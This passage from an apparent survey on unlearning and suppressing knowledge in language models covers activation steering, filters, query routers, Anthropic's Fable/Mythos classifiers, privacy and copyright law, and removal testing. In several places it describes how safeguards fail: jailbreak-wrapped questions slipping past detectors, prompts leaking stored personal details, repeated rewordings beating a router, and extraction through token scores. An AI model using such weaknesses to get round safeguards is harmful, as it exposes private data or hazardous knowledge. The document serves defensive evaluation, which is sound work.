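Wang and colleagues did run one test based on probabilities, which measures the share of training texts that can be recognised with false alarms again limited to 1%. That share fell from 4.1% before unlearning to about 1.4% on the two closed models, which appeared to show forgetting. But the test already missed 96% of the texts before unlearning, so the drop is weak evidence that the probabilities had changed much.

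The two studies also tested different procedures under similar names. In Turani and colleagues' version of retrieval-based unlearning, the operator edits the knowledge base so that the retrieved text no longer supports the correct answer. Turani and colleagues don't mention a confidentiality instruction, and Wang and colleagues' method succeeded only about 5% of the time without one. For in-context unlearning, Turani and colleagues rewrite the examples as generic text before putting them in the prompt, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues keep the examples and change their labels.

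Turani and colleagues came closest to Wang and colleagues' method when they added an instruction to refuse only to questions that resembled the forget set. The instruction's scores of 0.11 to 0.15 suggest that a more faithful version of Wang and colleagues' method would also have done badly on this measure.

The models were very different too. With the instruction to refuse, the smallest model's answers still had an overlap of 0.72 to 0.80 with the correct ones, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 without it. Overlap that high suggests the model wasn't refusing most of the questions. Thaker and colleagues had also found that a model trained on TOFU ignored their instruction. Small models that have just been trained to recite 4,000 answers seem to be poor at following an instruction to withhold them.

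Wang and colleagues' study is therefore the better guide to what ordinary users of a capable chatbot will see, at least for well-known topics. Turani and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that anyone who can see token scores or make the model continue from the start of an answer can still extract the knowledge. For the private individual, a retrieved instruction could stop one company's chatbot from offering their birthplace, but it wouldn't reduce the model's confidence in it.

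### Steering the model's activations

Turani and colleagues' own method, GUARD-IT, also acts only when a question resembles the forget set, but it changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Beforehand, the operator groups the forget documents by meaning, runs them through the model and records each group's average activation at one layer, about a quarter of the way through. The operator also records a single average for the retain documents.

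When a question arrives, a small separate model compares its meaning with each group. If the similarity is below 0.55 for every group, the main model runs unchanged. Otherwise the system averages the activations of the matching groups to get p, and removes the part that p shares with the retain average r:

v = p − (p·r / ‖r‖²) r.

It then scales v to the typical length of the model's activations, which gives v̂, and replaces the current activation h with

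h′ = (h − αv̂) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv̂‖.

The number α sets the strength of the change. The fraction at the end restores the activation's original length, so only its direction changes. For example, take h = (3, 4), which has length 5, with v̂ = (5, 0) and α = 0.2. The subtraction gives (2, 4), and restoring the length gives about (2.24, 4.47). Turani and colleagues include this step because changes in length can disrupt the later layers.

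Across the three Llama models, the forgetting score was between 0.53 and 0.68, close to that of the retrained models, and utility stayed within 0.01 of the original. For the two smaller models, TOFU's statistical test showed no clear difference from a retrained model when 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, but it did show one at 5%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 43.1 to 26.5, near the level of guessing, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

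The system depends on recognising questions about forgotten authors. It recognised 86% of them, and 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped the same questions in jailbreak prompts. It sent the rest to the unmodified model. Steering also failed to suppress some facts. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly gave the occupations of a forgotten author's parents, a florist and a game developer.

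A customer of a closed model can't use this method because it reads and changes activations inside the model. Turani and colleagues intend it for whoever runs the model and keeps the weights private. That could be the developer or a company that hosts an open-weight model for others. As with surrogates, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the steering.

### Learning a prompt for an image classifier

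An automatic search can produce the prompt instead of a person. In *Black-Box Forgetting*, Kuwana, Shibata and colleagues (2024) used one to find prompts that stop an image classifier from recognising chosen classes, such as dogs, while it continues to recognise others. The classifier was CLIP, which represents both images and text as lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each possible class and picks the closest match. Kuwana and colleagues replaced most of the words in these texts with numbers that the search could adjust.

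The researchers couldn't get gradients from a closed model, so they used CMA-ES, a trial-and-error search method. It tries a batch of random prompts, measures each one's loss and draws the next batch from near the best ones.

This search works badly with more than about ten numbers, and a prompt of 16 adjustable tokens with 512 numbers each has 8,192 numbers to adjust. Kuwana and colleagues therefore had the search adjust a much shorter code for each token, which a fixed random calculation expands to full length. Part of the code is shared by all the tokens, and the rest is specific to each one. The search adjusts these parts separately, so it never has to adjust many numbers at once.

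For classes that the model should keep, the loss is the ordinary one for classification. For photographs of classes it should forget, the loss is

−(1/C) · Σ log pᵢ,

where C is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. This is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. With two classes, it is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5 and 1.20 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Simply lowering the probability of "dog" could make the model label every dog a cat, and that pattern could reveal which class the operator wanted to hide.

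The researchers tested this on four image datasets. They usually chose 40% of the classes to forget and gave the search 1 to 16 example images per class. Their method did better than existing prompt-tuning methods for closed models, which they had adapted to the same task.

This method needs more access than many commercial services offer, because the service has to return a probability for every class and accept a prompt made of arbitrary numbers instead of words. It also relies on a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot doesn't have. Kuwana and colleagues distinguish their goal from removing the influence of particular training images. Their prompt makes a model stop recognising dogs, but it can't satisfy someone who wants a photograph of their own dog removed from the training data.

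### Keeping a copy of what should be forgotten

Like ULD's assistant, these systems need some record of what they are meant to suppress, and that record can defeat the purpose of the request. In-context unlearning puts Alice's whole record into the prompt and changes only the label. Wang and colleagues criticise it for storing sensitive examples, but when their own method has to suppress a training sample, it stores that sample in its knowledge base. Their example entry contains a person's name, home address and email address, followed by an instruction to keep them secret.

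This could be worse for the private individual than leaving the model alone. The operator would hold a file of the person's details and send it to the closed model's developer with every matching question. If a user got the model to ignore the instruction, it could reveal the details in the prompt, including any it had never learned. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, but leave open whether this would work against their method.

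The objection is weaker for other targets. A bookseller that wants its chatbot to avoid the plot of Harry Potter can store a description of it without revealing anything private or harming anyone. Descriptions of dangerous knowledge are riskier, but a short list of forbidden topics doesn't need to contain working instructions.

An operator can also store less. In Turani and colleagues' system, the instruction to refuse contains no facts about the subject. The system recognises a matching question from numerical summaries of the forget documents, so the documents themselves never enter the prompt. The summaries still come from the data that someone wanted removed, and Turani and colleagues say that the operator must protect them. A privacy request for complete erasure would therefore still be a problem, but a leak would probably expose much less than a file of names and addresses.

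The operator should review all its stored entries when the developer releases a new model. If the developer has left the individual's details out of the new training data, an old entry that describes those details would supply them to a model that was trained without them.

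## Filtering and rerouting queries to a closed model

A filter is a separate program that decides whether a question reaches the model or an answer reaches the user. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, it can work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A customer with text-only access can build one without the developer's help.

### Where the checks go

An input filter checks the user's question before the model receives it. If the question concerns the forgotten subject, the operator's software can refuse or rewrite it. An output filter checks the model's answer and replaces it with a refusal if it contains the forgotten material. A router also checks the question, but it sends flagged questions to a different model that lacks the knowledge, so the user still gets an answer.

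An operator can block both inputs and outputs that contain the private individual's name, and each filter catches cases the other misses. If a user asks by name where that person was born, the model may reply with only the name of a town, so only the input filter would catch the exchange. If a user instead asks which residents of the town have Wikipedia articles, the name appears only in the answer, so only the output filter can catch it.

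Output filters cost more because the operator pays for answers it then discards. They also work poorly with chatbots that display each word as the model produces it. The operator must either withhold the text until the check finishes or accept that users may see part of an answer before the filter cuts it off.

### Simple filters tested in 2024

When an instruction to forget had no effect on TOFU, Thaker and colleagues tried four output filters instead. One searched for the names of forgotten authors. Two others asked a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama-2-7B, whether the answer contained information about anyone on a list of names. The last was Llama-2-7B with a small added layer, which the researchers trained to recognise the forgotten authors. These were the results for 20 forgotten authors, or 10% of the total:

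| Filter | Blocked answers about forgotten authors | Correct answers kept about retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained layer | 97% | 93% |

The untrained Llama-2 filter blocked as many forgotten answers as GPT-4 did, but only because it blocked most of the retained answers too. It did better with a short list of names, keeping 75% of the retained answers when there were two names to check.

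Keyword search did well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues don't expect it to work in general, and they see the result as a sign that the benchmark makes the task too easy. Real users refer to people by job or family relationship, and two people can share a name. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it had written the invented biographies.

Using an outside company's model as the filter can create a new privacy problem. For example, a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records can't safely send that model's answers to GPT-4 for checking. The trained layer avoids this because the hospital could train and run it on a single graphics card of its own.

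Output filters can't help with WMDP, because each answer is a single letter. Thaker and colleagues instead used Llama-2-7B as an input filter there. They prompted it to classify first whether a question concerned topics such as biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question was on topic but unsuitable, their software prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The biology score fell only from 63.7 to 47.5, so most of the hazardous knowledge still got through.

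The filter did preserve most of the model's accuracy on neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter, and to 25.9% when RMU edited the weights. On computer security it fell from 65% to 64% with the filter and to 45% with RMU. A current model would probably make a better filter, but Thaker and colleagues didn't test any of their filters against users who try to get around them.

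### Controlled Behavioral Divergence

A router needs some way to recognise questions about the forgotten subject. Controlled Behavioral Divergence (CBD), which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, detects them by comparing two copies of a small model:

1. Take a small model that has never trained on the forget set, and make two identical copies. Freeze one of them, the reference.
2. Train the other copy, the probe, to give the answers in the forget set. At the same time, use a KL penalty to keep its predictions on the retain set close to the reference's.
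3. When a user asks a question, run it through both copies and measure how much their next-token probabilities differ. This is the question's score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, give the user the reference model's answer.
5. Otherwise, send the question to the large closed model.

The operator sets the threshold beforehand with sample questions from both sets. Nothing in the procedure requires the large model's weights or token scores.

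At each token position, the difference between the copies is

½ · [KL(reference ‖ probe) + KL(probe ‖ reference)],

and the score is the average over several positions. For written answers, both copies process the same continuation token by token. For multiple-choice questions, the software compares them near the point where the answer letter belongs.

Suppose the question is where the private individual was born, and only two towns are possible. The reference has not learned the answer and gives the right town a probability of 0.2. The probe has learned it and gives 0.9, so the difference is about 1.25. On an unrelated question, the two copies might give the same token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.62, a difference of less than 0.001. Any threshold between those two differences would separate the questions.

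### Telling near-identical questions apart

Real cases are harder because forget and retain questions can be worded almost identically. One of TOFU's forget questions asks whether anyone has adapted a certain author's works into films or series, and a retain question asks the same about another author. If the probe learns to respond to the wording, it gives both questions a high score and the router diverts both.

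Xie and colleagues first tried to prevent this by blocking changes to the probe's weights along the directions that retain questions use most. This worked for two authors but failed for 20, because both kinds of question share many directions, and blocking those also stopped the probe from learning the forgotten answers properly.

Their final version looks for directions that affect forget questions much more than retain questions. For each example, the gradient g shows how a change in the weights would alter the loss. For a direction v of length 1, the method compares

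average of (g·v)² on forget examples ÷ [average of (g·v)² on retain examples + μ],

where μ is a small positive number that keeps the result stable when the second average is close to zero. Imagine a direction tied to the wording of the film question, with averages of 10 and 9. It gets a ratio of about 1.1. A direction tied to the forgotten author's name, with averages of 4 and 0.5, gets about 8, although its total effect is smaller. The probe then learns the forget set only along the directions with the highest ratios.

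The table shows the chance that a random forget question scores higher than a random retain question. A coin flip would give 0.5.

| Authors to forget | Blocking retain directions | Choosing directions by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.478 | 0.960 |

With 20 authors to forget and the threshold Xie and colleagues chose, the first version of the router caught only 3.3% of the forget questions. The final version caught 93% and wrongly diverted 3% of the retain questions, but it needs a fairly complete set of examples. It did noticeably worse when the researchers chose the directions from only 100 or 200 of the 400 forget questions, and results became stable at 300.

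### Comparison across levels of access

Both copies came from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The table shows results for TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget and Llama-2-7B-chat as the large model. The weight edit shown is the one that kept the most utility in the same comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Probability, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
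|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.37 | 91.85 | 78.40 | 91.37 |
| DPO + KL penalty | Weights | 65.36 | 43.56 | 67.04 | 66.07 |
| CBD | Text only | 74.90 | 38.19 | 28.67 | 90.43 |
| *Retrained model* | Full | 73.12 | 39.90 | 32.78 | 87.66 |

CBD's utility was about 15% higher than that of the best weight-editing method, and its answers about forgotten authors were much closer to a retrained model's. NPO with retain training gave even closer answers but kept far less utility. The methods that correct token scores did worse than CBD here too, although ULD had slightly higher utility than CBD when only two authors had to be forgotten.

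A router has an advantage in this kind of test because it leaves the large model unchanged, so utility falls only when it diverts a question by mistake. A small model that never trained on the invented authors answers the diverted questions, so its answers resemble a retrained model's. The low probability of 28.67 therefore describes the combined system. The large model alone would still assign a probability of 78.40 to the answers meant to be forgotten.

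On WMDP, CBD lowered Zephyr-7B's overall score from 50.95 to 25.68, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while MMLU fell from 59.01 to 52.67. The strongest weight edit in that comparison, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, lowered the WMDP score to 26.44 but cut MMLU to 28.96.

Xie and colleagues left out RMU, the obvious method to compare against on this benchmark. The next table puts their results beside the earlier ones for the same model, though the starting scores differ a little between the two sets of tests.

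| Method | Access needed | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2024 tests | None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-2 input filter | Text only | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 |
| RMU | Weights | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| None, 2026 tests | None | 65.28 | 42.17 | 59.01 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | Weights | 27.42 | 26.07 | 28.96 |
| CBD | Text only | 25.77 | 25.36 | 52.67 |

CBD suppressed more than RMU, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6.3 points, compared with one point for RMU. If TinyLlama does no better than guessing on MMLU, a loss of that size means the router sent it nearly a fifth of the questions. Someone who holds the weights and keeps them private therefore has good reason to prefer RMU for suppressing hazardous knowledge, or to combine the two methods. For a customer of a closed model, CBD has the best published results among the text-only methods covered here.

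The test RMU passed was also stricter, because RMU's training never used WMDP's questions. Xie and colleagues prepared CBD's router with 600 samples from the three hazardous fields and 1,200 retain samples, then evaluated it on the full question sets. If those samples came from the benchmark, CBD was trained on about a sixth of the hazardous questions it was tested on.

### What the experiments leave open

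As in the score-correction experiments, the "closed" models were open-weight stand-ins. This matters less for CBD, because the router never uses the large model's token scores and would flag the same questions whichever large model was used. However, wrongly rerouting a question would matter more with a stronger model. Llama-2-7B and TinyLlama are both weak by current standards, but a GPT-6.2 Astra customer would notice at once if their question went to TinyLlama by mistake. The operator could choose a stronger fallback model, but it would also have to lack the forgotten knowledge.

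That condition is hard to meet outside TOFU. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the reference model may have learned related information in its own pretraining. If its training data included the private individual's Wikipedia article, it might give the right birthplace when the router sent it the question. The router might also miss the question, because the probe and the reference model would both have learned the answer and their outputs would hardly differ. Returning a fixed refusal instead of the reference model's answer would keep that model from revealing the birthplace, but the router could still miss the question.

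The probe creates the same privacy problem as ULD's assistant, because it learns the data that someone wants forgotten. A keyword filter stores much less, but even a list of blocked names reveals who has asked for removal.

Xie and colleagues also didn't test reworded questions or attempts to trick the router. The method needs fairly little compute. Preparation took about three minutes and fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, and each question must then pass through two small models before the large one starts.

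### False alarms when the subject is rare

Xie and colleagues report 95% routing accuracy on TOFU, where forget questions were common. That figure is the average of 93% and 97%, as it would be if the test had equal numbers of forget questions and other questions. In ordinary use, very few questions concern any one forgotten subject, so the same error rates would produce a different mix of mistakes.

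Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, 10 of which concern the target. With 93% detection and 3% false alarms, the router would sort them like this:

| | Diverted | Sent to the large model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the target | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| About anything else | 30 | 960 | 990 |

About three in four of the diverted questions are unrelated to the target. Overall accuracy would be about 97%, lower than the 99% that a router would score by never diverting anything.

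The imbalance is far greater for questions about one private individual. If 100 questions in a million concern that person, the router catches 93 of them but also mistakenly diverts about 30,000 others, so more than 99% of the questions it sends to the weaker model are about something else.

This is probably too pessimistic for most traffic, because the 3% comes from questions that closely resemble the forgotten ones. CBD's scores on TOFU's 117 questions about general world facts were identical to the original model's, so the router seems to have diverted none of them. A chatbot about novelists would have far more false alarms than one about plumbing. The operator should measure its false alarm rate on a sample of its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

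Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more target questions through. Even a 7% miss rate is a weakness if users can try again. If each new wording had an independent 7% chance of getting past the router, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. Different wordings of one question are not independent, so the real figure could be lower, or higher for someone who learns which wordings work. An operator concerned about this should check each question and also look for repeated attempts by the same user.

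### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Developers that could edit a model's weights sometimes filter or reroute queries instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that they share "identical model weights".

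Anthropic calls these measures safeguards and doesn't present them as unlearning. It deliberately leaves the knowledge in the weights because researchers who need it use the same weights. The measures are still a large-scale version of the filters and routers described above, and they give some idea of how such systems behave with real users.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, smaller AI systems called classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. They check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. The software then sends the request to an Opus model, a less capable member of the Claude family, and tells the user about the switch. API customers have to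 turn this fallback on themselves, and otherwise the model stops.

A fallback to Opus hurts the user much less than a fallback to TinyLlama would, because Opus is a strong general model. But Opus has some knowledge of biology, so this design reduces the help a dangerous request receives without eliminating it. Opus's own safeguards may also block the request.

False alarms were a problem from the start. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it set the classifiers cautiously and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Security researchers soon complained. SC Media quoted one at IBM who said Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post, and another who said asking for secure code set off the safeguards.

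Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, while a false alarm would only frustrate someone. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then sent about 85% fewer biology questions to Opus, mostly because the classifier blocked fewer everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus.

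Anthropic changed the boundary within two months of launch by retraining a small classifier, and it can set a different boundary for approved researchers. A weight edit would have been much harder to adjust. Removing the knowledge from the weights would also have taken it from everyone, including vaccine developers who need to know how to grow the pathogen they are targeting.

The drawback is that the protection depends entirely on the classifiers. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps records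 of all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It also charges for some requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears, which makes repeated attempts more expensive.

Like any filter outside the weights, the classifiers would offer no protection if someone stole the model.

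## Judging whether a removal is good enough

Anyone testing a removal first needs to know what it was meant to achieve. A business that wants its chatbot to avoid a subject can judge the removal by the chatbot's answers. A private individual may have a legal right to erasure, which in Europe can cover the information held in the model as well as its answers.

### What European data protection law asks

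Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Ren and colleagues list the main grounds: the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, which a developer might invoke for facts from a Wikipedia article. Article 12 gives the company one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, so a developer can't put off a request until it trains its next model.

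The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities, held in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The board therefore rejected a general rule that weights contain no personal data because they are only numbers, and national authorities have to judge each model separately.

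The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries. An authority has to consider direct access to the model and all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology.

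An output filter does little to meet this standard. It makes users less likely to obtain the individual's birthplace, but the developer can switch it off and query the model. A model that doesn't meet the standard falls under the GDPR, so people can exercise their right to erasure, but it isn't automatically unlawful.

The EDPB lists both training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" and output filters among the optional safeguards that could help a developer justify its use of personal data. Because these safeguards are optional, the list doesn't settle whether blocking an answer satisfies an erasure request.

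If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can require it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether retraining would solve the problem. If training the model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer would probably argue that retraining it for one person is disproportionate.

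The board also expects businesses that deploy another company's model to check where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found that the developer broke the law.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

A German court took a firmer position on what weights contain after GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the words as probability values, because someone can retrieve the lyrics from the parameters.

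The evidence in GEMA v OpenAI came from the models' answers. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* describes simple prompts, such as a request for the lyrics or refrain of a named song. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and, as PwC's *LG München* explains, ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

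The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. By the court's reasoning, an output filter would keep the lyrics out of answers but leave an infringing copy in the weights. A weight edit is harder to classify. If an edited model no longer outputs a song but relearns it after brief fine-tuning, another court would have to decide whether the song is still retrievable.

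The judgment isn't final. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025, and Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected memorisation to be its core issue. The appeal was still open on 31 July 2026, when the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had also won most of its case against the music generator Suno.

In the Suno case, the same court again found that memorisation in the model was a reproduction. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also keep an imperfect copy. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a UK court's ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The Suno judgment wasn't final either, and the EU's Court of Justice could eventually decide the question for all member states.

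### Orders to delete whole models

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete entire models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled customers about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had built with their pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

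These settlements involved specialised models and the improper collection or use of many people's data, so they don't show that the FTC would order a developer to delete a general chatbot because of one person's request.

### How developers answer requests

Since 2023, OpenAI has offered a form for asking it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, but this remedy can be limited. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, which would block all information about them.

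Blocking a name also affects other people with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it tried to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority came close to accepting less than full removal. It let ChatGPT return to the country after OpenAI agreed to erase inaccurate information about people on request, though OpenAI said it couldn't correct that information. The decision didn't establish that blocking an answer counts as erasure, and no European authority appears to have ruled that it does.

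### Comparing with a retrained model

Someone with full access can compare the unlearned model with models retrained without the forget set. The comparison should use several retrained models, because training involves chance. Suppose five retrained models give the individual's home town a probability of between 0.02 and 0.05. An unlearned model that gives it 0.04 falls within that range. One that gives it 0.30 still favours the right answer, and one that gives it 0.00001 has suppressed it more than retraining would.

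Few developers could afford to train a large model five times, but a developer can set up a cheaper test before training. The developer writes biographies of 200 invented people, chooses 100 at random and includes only those in the training data. It later removes the 100 with the same unlearning method it uses for real requests. The other 100 serve as a baseline because the model was never trained on them. If a tester can't tell the two groups apart, the method has passed on these examples. Real people may be harder to remove, since their details often appear on many pages.

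A score that leaves out the retrained model can be misleading. Gao and colleagues divide the accuracy a model loses on forgotten material by the accuracy it loses elsewhere. After three TOFU unlearning requests, a model using their method, O³, had lost a total of 140.1 points across two sets of forget questions and 1.3 points across three other tests, a ratio of about 108. Losing 0.3 points instead of 1.3 would have raised the ratio to 467, although users would hardly notice the difference. The ratio also keeps rising when a model forgets more than a retrained one would.

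The developer's records matter as much as the scores, because the retrained model also learns from any copy the developer missed. An auditor should ask how the developer searched for the individual's details, which near-copies it found, and whether old checkpoints still contain those details.

### Tests that need the weights

Someone with only the weights should first remove any filter, added prompt or separate adapter, and then test the model itself. Fine-tuning the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others can show whether the facts are still there, but the result depends on how the tester divides them.

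Suppose the forget set contains 40 unrelated facts about the person. The tester fine-tunes the model on 20 of them and asks about the other 20. If the model now gets 12 of those right, it can't have learned them from the fine-tuning text. Some answers may be lucky guesses, so the tester repeats the procedure on a model that never had the data. If that model gets 3 right, the gap of 9 suggests the facts remained in the weights.

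This is better evidence than how quickly the model relearns the 20 facts in the fine-tuning text, because a model can learn fast even if it holds no information about the task, as in Rosati and colleagues' one-weight example.

Someone who downloads a model but has no clean model can write 40 equally guessable facts about an invented person and run the same test on them. The score on the 20 held-back facts shows how many facts a model can get right by guessing.

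A tester can use an internal probe to look for the information without changing the model. The tester records the model's activations as it reads the names of thousands of people, then trains a small classifier to predict each person's country of birth from the activations. If the classifier also works for people the model was meant to forget, the model still contains some of the information. The classifier should fail for those same people when the tester repeats the procedure on a clean model, because otherwise it may be relying on clues in the names themselves.

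Testers can learn little about a single fact from a probe, because a classifier choosing among four countries is right a quarter of the time by chance. A probe's failure to find the fact is also weak evidence of removal, since the tester may have probed the wrong layer. Jang and Lee found that information survived in the middle layers of image classifiers whose final decisions suggested it was gone.

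### Tests through text alone

A tester who can see only a model's answers has to ask varied questions. The questions used for unlearning are a poor guide, because a model can learn to avoid them and still answer others on the subject. When Gao and colleagues used SOGD, a version of gradient difference, for a first TOFU request, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.7% on the questions used in unlearning, but only from 90.0% to 76.0% on held-back questions from the same distribution.

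The format of the question matters too. In the 2025 study *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 200 well-known people, then asked about each of them in four formats:

- a direct question
- a sentence with a blank to fill
- a multiple-choice question
- a question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character

The table shows the percentage drop in the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The last column shows this drop for direct questions whose answers the model was supposed to retain, so a smaller number is better there.

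| Method | Direct | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Direct, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| "I don't know" training | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| "I don't know" with DPO | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 | 33 |

Training the model to say "I don't know" looked best on direct questions, the format used in training. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. It also lowered the probability of correct answers nearly as much for questions the model was supposed to keep answering as for those it was supposed to forget. The model had largely learned to refuse a type of question, regardless of whom it was about.

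Gradient ascent and NPO trained the model on ordinary text, so their effect carried over from direct questions to fill-in-the-blank questions. They worked less well when the answer used different tokens. For example, training can make "1947" less likely after Stephen King's name without making "A" less likely when option A is 1947. Spelling out an answer also replaces its usual tokens with smaller ones that the training never suppressed.

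Tests on the model Mistral-7B show why testers need retained questions in every format. NPO reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for forgotten people and by 72% for retained knowledge, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers. Without retained questions in that format, testers could have mistaken the 80% drop for thorough forgetting.

The researchers' own method, ROCR, changes one layer so that the model treats one person as another, for instance Stephen King as Donald Trump. On Llama-3, it reduced the probability of correct direct answers by 71%, but reduced the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by only 24%. Using it for the private individual's request would also be risky, because the model could describe someone else's life as theirs.

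These were all plain questions, with no attempt to trick the model. A tester should add paraphrases, questions in other languages, requests for a story about the person, and questions that reverse a fact, such as asking who was born in a particular town instead of where the person was born.

Repetition matters because a chatbot's answers vary. If the model reveals the birthplace once in 200 answers on average, a tester who asks 50 times will miss it about 78% of the time. More generally, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent attempts is

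(1 − p)ⁿ.

If none of n independently sampled answers to a prompt reveals the removed fact, a tester can be 95% confident that the model leaks it in less than about 3/n of answers to that prompt. After 300 clean answers, that limit is about 1%. A popular chatbot could still leak the fact many times at that rate.

Membership inference, which tests only whether a particular text was in the training data, usually relies on token scores. A tester who sees only the model's answers can give it the opening of a passage and check whether it continues word for word, or show it the original passage mixed with three paraphrases and ask it to pick the original. A model that guessed at random would pick correctly for 25 of 100 passages on average, and its chance of getting 40 or more right is below one in a thousand.

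Even a score of 40 doesn't prove that the model trained on the passages, because the originals may be better written than the paraphrases. The tester can partly check this with passages that the same author published after the model's training ended. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), which the EDPB cites, raises a broader objection. To know how often a test gives false alarms, the tester needs a comparable model that never trained on the text, and outsiders almost never have one.

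Publishers can prepare a sounder test for future models. Before posting an article, they write 1,000 random sentences of the same kind and include one of them, chosen at random. If a later model scores that sentence as the most predictable of the 1,000, it was probably trained on it, since a model that wasn't would have only a one in 1,000 chance of doing this. The test requires an API that scores text supplied by the customer.

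### Why answers can't prove removal

Suppose a provider retrains a model without the individual's article, then puts the original model back into service behind a router. The router uses the retrained model for every question about the individual and for any other prompt on which the two models would differ. Users would get the same answers as from the retrained model alone, so no number of prompts could reveal that the original weights were still on the server.

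Real filters and routers are imperfect, so persistent testing may expose them. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is strong evidence that it contains the passage, which is how GEMA won without seeing any weights. But a refusal or wrong answer could come from retraining, a weight edit, a filter or an instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model still contains the passage.

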